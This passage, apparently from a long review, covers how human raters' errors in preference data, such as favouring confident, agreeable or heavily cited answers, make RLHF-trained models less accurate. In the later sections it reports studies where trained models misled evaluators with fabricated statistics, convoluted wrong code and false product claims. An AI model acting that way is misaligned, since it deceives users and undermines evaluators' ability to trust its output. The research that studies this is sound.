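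The miracle-cure answer changes the outcome even though nobody ranked it first. Without it, raters would choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, and that answer would get the higher reward. In training, the alternatives are mostly answers that the model happened to write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, contrasts this with an ordinary election, which has a fixed list of candidates. A chatbot has a vast space of possible answers, and the model changes as developers collect data.

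Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the well-informed majority pretended to prefer the miracle cure, which they know to be false, to the hedged answer, the hedged answer's count would fall to 40% and the accurate answer would win with 60%.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Each poorer student loses far more without the information than each well-off user loses by seeing it, but a comparison counts their preferences equally. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Similarly, if a minority of raters are experts who know that an answer is dangerously wrong, each expert's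 vote counts no more than that of someone who mildly prefers the answer's tone.

Their own method trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. In one version, the answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The drop showed that the raters had judged by different standards.

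The researchers then used the bottom of each range as the score, to penalise answers on which the standards conflicted. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one about 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so about 13% of the time and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness. A developer could use the same approach to flag factual claims that divide raters, but it would not show which raters were right or catch an error they all shared.

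### Which errors cancel out

Some rater errors do little harm. Suppose 40% of raters know which of two answers is true and always choose it, while the other 60% guess at random. The true answer then wins 70% of the comparisons. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the true one more than 99.9% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than its typical rater. This is the same sharpening that exaggerated the slight preference for source X, but here it favors the truth.

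Now suppose that the 60% share a misconception and always choose the false answer. The true answer wins only 40% of the comparisons, and the tuned model gives it about 2% of the time. There are as many knowledgeable raters as before, but the others now all make the same error, and collecting more judgements from the same pool would only measure that error more precisely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if random influences on raters' judgements are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. This ranking places true answers above false ones only if raters, on average, value true answers more.

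Raters with no fixed bias could still make errors in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who rate distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of judgements come from raters in this state, and the state raises their preference for such answers by 15 percentage points, the preference across all judgements rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. That increases the reward gap by about 0.12. With the β of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, a language model that had given the two kinds of answer equally often would give the comforting kind about 77% of the time.

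Shared working conditions could also make a pool of raters less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, are worth only about 48 independent raters. The correlation does not make the average shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Checks for agreement between raters may also miss the shift, since raters under the same strain would agree with one another.

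These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it, but contains no rater data. Most of its evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes from content moderation, where workers review harmful material. The paper predicts an effect on emotional tone, which would reduce accuracy only where a comforting answer leaves a false belief uncorrected.

Cognitive biases are a better-documented source of shared error. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

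Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to reduce the influence of these judgements. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a multiplier on the reward gap that represents how reliable raters are. A comparison with a multiplier near zero barely affects the rewards. Developers normally use the same multiplier for every comparison, but Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate whether each chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered the multiplier when it probably did.

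Simulated raters marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four on a large set of test questions. Models trained with a fixed multiplier gave the correct answer about 1.8% of the time, although 25% of the labels had favoured it. The tuned-policy formula predicts this sharpening. Models trained with the adjusted multiplier gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training. When the simulated raters were right half the time, the figures were 47.9% with the fixed multiplier and 82.7% with the adjusted one.

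The method worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. The model's rate of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. So the correction needed some information about right answers that did not come from the raters. The method made no significant difference on TruthfulQA, which suggests that removing these reasoning errors does not make a model more truthful in general.

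Raters can supply such information themselves when an answer is easy to check. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, for example, is false whoever reads it. Cheng reports no experiments and overstates how neatly errors can be listed, since an answer can mislead through what it leaves out. But the central point is consistent with the formulas, because if raters reliably reject false answers, a reward model that predicts their choices will also favour true ones.

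Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to bring harder questions closer to this situation. A developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and train another AI system to point out reasons for doubt before the person decides. The developer could also look for the few labels that affect the model unusually strongly, then recheck or discard them. These measures may help most if training already favours honest answers, because an occasional bad label would then be less likely to change what the model learns. But if a model needs 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly, they estimate that it can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of comparisons. Much of that disagreement was probably a difference in taste, but ordinary preference data are still far from that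 standard.

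## How human raters judge truth and sources

Mistakes that many raters share can train a model to be confidently wrong, while random mistakes do little harm. Researchers have studied how people judge answers, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes, by running experiments with paid raters and by looking for patterns in large collections of existing votes.

### How much a false claim counts against an answer

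When raters give a single overall verdict, factual accuracy may have little influence on it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers collected 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

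They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study could not establish how much raters mind them.

The small effect of false statements could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The error checkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable labels tend to make a factor look less important than it is, so the regression may understate how much raters dislike the errors they spot.

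Checkers also found it hard to separate truth from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions asked checkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but checkers still marked these irrelevant answers as less factual. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

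In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) asked participants to choose between two ChatGPT answers to questions about events too recent for the model to have information on. One answer included an admission that ChatGPT might lack the information, and the other confidently presented false information. The instructions explained this difference, so participants didn't have to notice the errors themselves. In the first version of the experiment, 71 people made five choices each, and they chose the false answer in 247 of 355 cases (70%).

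Another 80 people did the same task, but after each choice they had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true. If they got this wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. They chose the falsehood almost as often, in 273 of 400 choices (68%), and in 85% of those cases they judged the sentence correctly, so they apparently knew that they had picked something false. Yet when asked how important it was for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, this group gave an average answer of 4.8 out of 5.

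These results fit the heavy penalty for refusals that Hosking and colleagues found, but they are weak evidence about raters in general. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small tasks, who received $0.50 for about three minutes' work. They had no use for the answers, and the researchers asked which one they preferred, so some may have judged the writing. The statistical tests also treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

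The paper's table of choices by gender lists the 247 choices in the first version under the honest answer and the other 108 under the falsehood. The abstract, the main text and a later table give the opposite, so the labels in the gender table are probably swapped. The gender table also lists 278 choices of the falsehood in the second version, but the text gives 273.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found a different pattern when the truthful option was more useful. They made copies of ordinary ChatGPT answers with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. Participants preferred the unmarked version in 60% of choices, and some said it looked neater. Among participants who had to check a sentence afterwards, the figure fell to 51%. The markings helped with that task, whereas an admission of ignorance gave people nothing they could use.

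### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

A rater who can't easily check a claim may go by how sure it sounds. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers supplied 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts, again including quality checks. The researchers also annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out texts in which the model refused to answer.

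| Instruction to the model | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The cautious texts probably had fewer real errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they were the least accurate.

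The paper's three authors produced the second set of annotations, which it calls "expert". They knew what they expected to find, had written the style instructions and could probably recognise the results. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Independent fact-checkers would have made the comparison more convincing, although a bias would have to be large to explain a tenfold difference on the assertive texts.

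Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But the workers earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read both texts and check each for seven kinds of error. WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes per comparison, even though they did not have to find their own evidence.

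Texts that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't establish that the tone caused the higher scores, since people may also hear more authority in an answer that is good for other reasons. A text also didn't have to sound assertive to score well, as Cohere's Command 52B scored similarly to other models that sounded more assertive.

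Raters may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for phrases that express confidence or uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements a little more often than statements with either kind of phrase.

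Readers take a plain statement as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the system or look up the answer themselves. When the opening was plain, such as "The answer is", they relied on the system nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

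The differences in the preference data are small, but a reward model can enlarge them. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capitals, followed by opening words such as "I think it's" but no answers, so it was scoring only the phrasing. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86.

Raters have some reason to dislike uncertainty, because doubt can be a sign of error. Zhou and colleagues also gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the uncertain texts in the preference data were also less accurate. If they were, raters may have rejected some of them for good reason.

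A rater who avoids hedged answers would therefore often avoid wrong ones. The habit is more harmful when the evidence itself is uncertain. If trials of the sleep supplement conflict, an accurate answer has to mention the conflict, and a rater who prefers a definite yes or no will reward a less accurate answer.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

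Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, although other features sometimes ranked higher. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6%, so neither agreement nor truth dominated the raters' choices. GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness labels, so the regression could have missed errors that GPT-4 shared with the raters.

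Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how far an answer agreed with a user's claim and whether the claim was sound. In one validation test, the grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of the majority of human labellers on 92% of items. The researchers applied the grader to three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

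| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | Users of a public website | Annotators from five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Sound factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Unsound moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Differences are in percentage points.*

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in all three datasets the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference also appears where the user was right. Sharma and colleagues may therefore have partly measured deserved agreement, although they tried to hold truthfulness constant in their regression.

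The Chatbot Arena figure for unsound moral and interpersonal claims is the most worrying. On that site, people vote on answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had predicted that a preference for agreement would be strongest in this situation if it came largely from misconceptions that users and raters share. The figure fits their prediction, but the totals do not, because Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more across all claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of people rating answers to their own questions.

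Sharma and colleagues also tested how raters choose between truth and agreement. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers, who could not use the internet, to compare two answers to each. One corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The false beliefs were attributed to someone else, so the crowdworkers had no stake in defending them.

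The test was demanding because, for each misconception, the researchers had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with it and used a reward model to pick the best. Ordinary chatbot answers would usually be less persuasive, though training against a reward model tends to make them more persuasive too.

The explanations in the corrections probably mattered as well. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored corrections with explanations higher than the agreeable answer. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer above even explained corrections almost half the time.

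### What citations add to an answer's appeal

Citations should help raters tell a well-founded answer from one that merely sounds convincing. In the largest test of how people respond to citations, users of a website put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 of these votes. They added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each related to winning.

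Answers with more citations won more often. The estimated advantage was 0.209, which can be read as a difference in reward between two answers. A one-unit lead in citations, on the researchers' normalised scale, would give an answer about a 55% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched one. Longer answers had a larger advantage, estimated at 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had an AI model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had an estimated effect of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for citations to irrelevant pages. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A chatbot answering the supplement question might therefore gain almost as much by linking to a general page about sleep as by linking to a trial of the supplement.

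These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough. Some of the irrelevant pages covered a related topic or said something subtly different from the claim, so a voter could easily mistake them for support. Even so, the votes give a developer little basis for teaching a chatbot to cite pages that support its claims, since a reward model trained on the votes would score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one.

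The type of source mattered less than the number of citations. Answers that cited programming sites, community platforms or social media did slightly better, with estimates of 0.057 to 0.073, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, at −0.071. Each of these effects would change a 50% chance of winning by less than two percentage points.

Miroyan and colleagues looked at answers that cited Wikipedia and lost the vote. They suggest its articles are often too broad for the question, or too old when the user wants current information. In one example, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports section, which was more up to date. Voters may therefore reject an answer that cites Wikipedia because the article doesn't fit the question well, even if they consider Wikipedia reliable.

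Different groups of raters would teach a model different things about the same sites. DeepMind told GopherCite's raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and the leaked Surge AI spreadsheet barred workers from using Reddit. Search Arena's users slightly disfavoured Wikipedia and slightly favoured the group of community sites that includes Reddit. None of these instructions or preferences came from checking how often the sites are right.

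### When ordinary people judge well

People seem to judge sources better when researchers ask about the sources themselves. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) reported two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 participants. They asked people how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The sources came from three categories, including mainstream outlets and hyperpartisan websites. They concluded that social media companies might reduce misinformation by giving more prominence to outlets that people trust. Rand told MIT News that the approach looked promising for removing "really bad content".

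Telling a major newspaper from a hyperpartisan website is easier than the task most raters face. It requires only a rough idea of their reputations, and averaging the ratings of about a thousand people removes much of the individual error. A rater comparing two answers about a supplement may have to choose between a health agency and a medical journal, both reputable, and decide which is right about a particular claim. The experiments also covered only the United States.

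The crowd's success depended in part on people's distrust of outlets they did not know. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from participants who were unfamiliar with an outlet, the crowd became much less effective, probably because many unreliable websites are obscure and unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning. The same distrust would count against a specialist sleep journal that few people have heard of, however accurate it is.

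Crowds may also be able to help with fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared politically balanced groups of ordinary people with professional fact-checkers. Balance helps when raters' errors follow their politics, but not when both sides share a misconception, as could well be the case with a belief in sleep supplements. Balance is also hard to achieve when a few people supply much of the data, as they did for WebGPT.

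The question raters answer affects their judgments, even when the raters and texts are similar. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who checked for errors also gave each text an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of workers who judged only quality. Asking raters to look for false claims before they choose an answer is therefore a simple way to improve their judgments, although it cannot help with errors they miss.

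People can also learn which signals to trust if they find out whether they were right. Zhou and colleagues turned their questions about capital cities into a 50-round game. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. In one version, the AI system sounded certain only when it was right and doubtful only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and almost none of the doubtful ones.

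In another version of the game, the system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Once its confidence became a reliable guide, players were still only 86% accurate, compared with 98% for players whose system had started out too doubtful. Early experience with an overconfident chatbot could make people worse at judging a better one. But each version had only 25 players, and unlike them, a person comparing answers about a supplement has no score to learn from.

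More time and access to search should also help, but these studies did not measure by how much. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could search but spent only a few minutes on each pair, while Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not search. Neither team compared raters who had different amounts of time or different access to search.

Search can also mislead a careful rater. For *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student research project at the University of Chicago, Dunn looked for false claims that would pass increasingly strict checks. The strictest check required several reputable sources and another that the evaluator had to find independently. Even this check let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that people can foresee the future by paranormal means. Dunn could cite an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, a Canadian public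 broadcaster's article and two books by academics, all of which an evaluator could reasonably read as support.

Dunn tested the procedures alone and deliberately looked for cases that would defeat them, so the example doesn't show how often they fail. It does suggest why they can fail. Believers in the paranormal use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, and most of the top search results seemed to support the false claim. An evaluator who spent longer reading them would have found more apparent support for it.

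## What training on rater preferences does to a model's accuracy

Raters sometimes reward wrong answers that are confident, agreeable or full of citations. To find out whether training on their choices also makes a model less accurate, researchers have to test the same model before and after training, using a check that does not depend on the raters.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such a test with human evaluators. They distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* is what a developer wants, such as a correct answer. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time. The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model. RLHF directly raises only the training reward, so the researchers measured how the other two changed.

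They used two tasks. In the reading task, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

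The two models, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

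Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of a model had produced the output.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
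|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row gives the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. The researchers calculated it only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of problems. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than random guessing, although the researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval.

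Carelessness does not explain the increase in evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, compared with 540). A few gullible evaluators do not explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

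### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it became more persuasive after training. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong choice.

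The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before this training, an argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the error easy to spot. The trained model's arguments usually supported one answer throughout, and its mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Some passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, which the model had never seen in training. The programs also became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separately named parts. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The evaluator could see the mistake in the first program by reading it. The second was too complicated to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests, all of which it passed.

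This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and a wrong answer with an obvious fault tends to score badly. If the model doesn't get better at the task, a growing share of its wrong answers will have faults that are hard to see.

### Time limits and small models

The time limits probably made the effect look larger. Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Their verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not test whether longer sessions would have helped.

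But the raters whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the false positive rate still rose by 24 points, so giving training raters more time is not enough to prevent the problem. Three minutes is not unusually short for this kind of work. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers probably spent less than that on a pair of texts, and Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous voters on public sites may spend only about a minute.

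The size of the models is a more serious limitation. A larger model would probably answer more of the questions correctly and leave evaluators fewer errors to miss, but it might also defend its wrong answers more convincingly. Results from 7-billion-parameter models cannot show which effect is stronger in current commercial chatbots.

*Machine Bullshit* reports a related experiment on Llama 3 8B, a newer but similarly small model. The model played a shopping assistant for a shopper who asked for a particular feature. The researchers tested it before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and controlled what it knew about the cheapest of three products. Another AI model then classified the assistant's claims.

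| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The assistant became more accurate when the truth was good news and much less accurate otherwise. Across the three equal-sized sets of scenarios, the share of accurate reports fell from about 71% to 44%, if admitting that the information is missing counts as accurate. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

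The researchers chose the cheapest product so that an honest answer would often disappoint the shopper. The percentages therefore measure how far training can push a model when truth and satisfaction conflict. Many questions in ordinary conversations involve no such conflict.

Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true but misleading. An investment assistant, for example, might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. After RLHF, such statements reduced the quality of shoppers' decisions almost twice as much as before. A test that marks each statement true or false would miss this change, so a model's accuracy score can overstate how well it informs people.

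### Tuning on general preferences

Most preference data covers more than a single task like reading or shopping. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four older models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public collection, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They tested each model after every training stage.

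In the first stage, the models imitated only the chosen replies. In the second, the researchers trained one copy of each model with a reward model and another with DPO. They measured truthfulness with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% of its starting value, equivalent to a drop from 40% to 30%. The imitation stage caused most of the fall.

Preference data can affect a model before any reward is involved. A model trained to imitate chosen replies learns to reproduce what they contain, including errors that raters overlooked or considered less important than helpfulness.

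The training did improve the models' recognition of morally wrong actions, which the data covered more directly. Before it, the models failed to recognise that such actions were wrong 56.8% of the time. This fell to 38.3% with the reward model and 40.3% with DPO. The comparisons included judgements about harmful replies, but nobody had selected them to teach the models to avoid popular misconceptions.

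Li and colleagues used *influence functions* to trace the changes to particular training examples. These estimate how a model's behaviour on a test would change if one training example counted slightly more. The calculation compares the direction in which training on the example would move the model's parameters with the direction that would make the model's new test answers more likely. The more closely the two directions match, the more that example probably contributed to the change. For the version trained with a reward model, they traced the reward model's scores instead.

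Li and colleagues then averaged the contributions on a scale from −1 to 1. For the two largest models, the averages for truthfulness and four other traits ranged from −0.018 to 0.124. They interpret a low average as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change. If so, a developer might be able to remove the most damaging comparisons and keep the rest.

In one comparison that researchers examined for its effect on truthfulness, the question was which candy sells best in the United States. Neither reply named a candy, so the model could not learn the answer from the rater's choice. The researchers picked this example because it looked harmful and then checked its influence score, so it illustrates the method but does little to validate it. Retraining a model without the suspect examples would be a more direct test, but it takes more computation than using influence functions.

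TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format adds another uncertainty, because a model might pick the wrong option from a list but write a sensible answer in conversation. Li and colleagues expect similar results in larger models but did not test any.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that preference tuning alone can also teach a model a specific false claim. In one controlled test, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general test hardly changed (63.2% before tuning and 62.9% after).

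### Preferences built from checked facts

The same training methods can make a model more accurate if the preferences come from fact-checking. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) with a procedure called FactTune. They automated the fact-checking because professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model.

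The researchers' main version used FActScore, a program that splits a text into short claims, checks each one against Wikipedia and scores the text by the share that pass. If a biography called the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris, the program should accept his birthplace and reject his instrument. The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt, compared the answers in pairs and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

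The test covered people and medical conditions that did not appear in the training data. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on ordinary human preferences. The tuned model also made more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than it had before DPO, so it had not improved simply by making fewer statements.

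A second version needed no reference text. It scored each claim by sampling a language model's answer to the corresponding question 20 times and taking the share of answers that agreed. Tian and colleagues justify this with evidence that models tend to be more consistent when they are right. But a misconception the model repeats consistently would also score high, so this version is less suited to correcting widely shared errors.

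Better training answers do not always make a better model. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, comparing two sources of preferred answers. In one, they used FActScore to pick the best and worst of the answers the model wrote from memory. In the other, the preferred answers came from a copy of the model that could consult documents, and the rejected ones from the model working from memory. Consulting documents raised the original model's score from 39.1% to 55.4%.

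| Source of the preferred answers | FActScore before DPO | After DPO | False claims per biography after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model working from memory | 37.9% | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Model with documents | 35.7% | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate answers made the model much less accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those answers that the model did not know. A model trained to produce such details without the documents may learn to write detailed biographies whether or not it knows the details. Training on excellent answers by human experts carries the same risk. This might also help explain why the imitation stage caused most of the damage in Li and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested that.

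Lin and colleagues tested their full method on a 70-billion-parameter model. They separated requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. For factual requests, they used the model's own answers in the imitation stage and added pairs of answers ranked by a fact-checking program. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher for accuracy on biographies than one trained in the usual way. On general requests, an AI judge preferred its answers over the other model's 51.2% of the time, so the extra accuracy did not make it less helpful on that measure.

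### What extra accuracy can cost

Biographies are easy to fact-check automatically because Wikipedia covers most famous people well. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on biographies using several preference methods. Nearly all the methods improved its biographies, but they performed poorly on other tests, including open-ended questions and questions based on false assumptions. Training a model to be careful about biographical facts does not necessarily make it more careful about other subjects, such as sleep supplements.

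A factuality reward can also encourage answers that are accurate but unhelpful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues studied this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), using Llama 3.1 8B and six sets of questions that call for long answers. An automated checker searched Google for evidence on each claim, and GPT-4o judged whether a trained model's answer was better than the original model's.

The researchers compared DPO, which learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, with reinforcement learning on answers that the model wrote during training. In the reinforcement learning, one reward was based on the share of claims that passed the check, another on the number of supported claims, and a third on whether an AI judge preferred the answer to the original model's.

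| Training | Claims without support | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO on checked pairs | 32.2% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for accuracy | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for accuracy and overall quality | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

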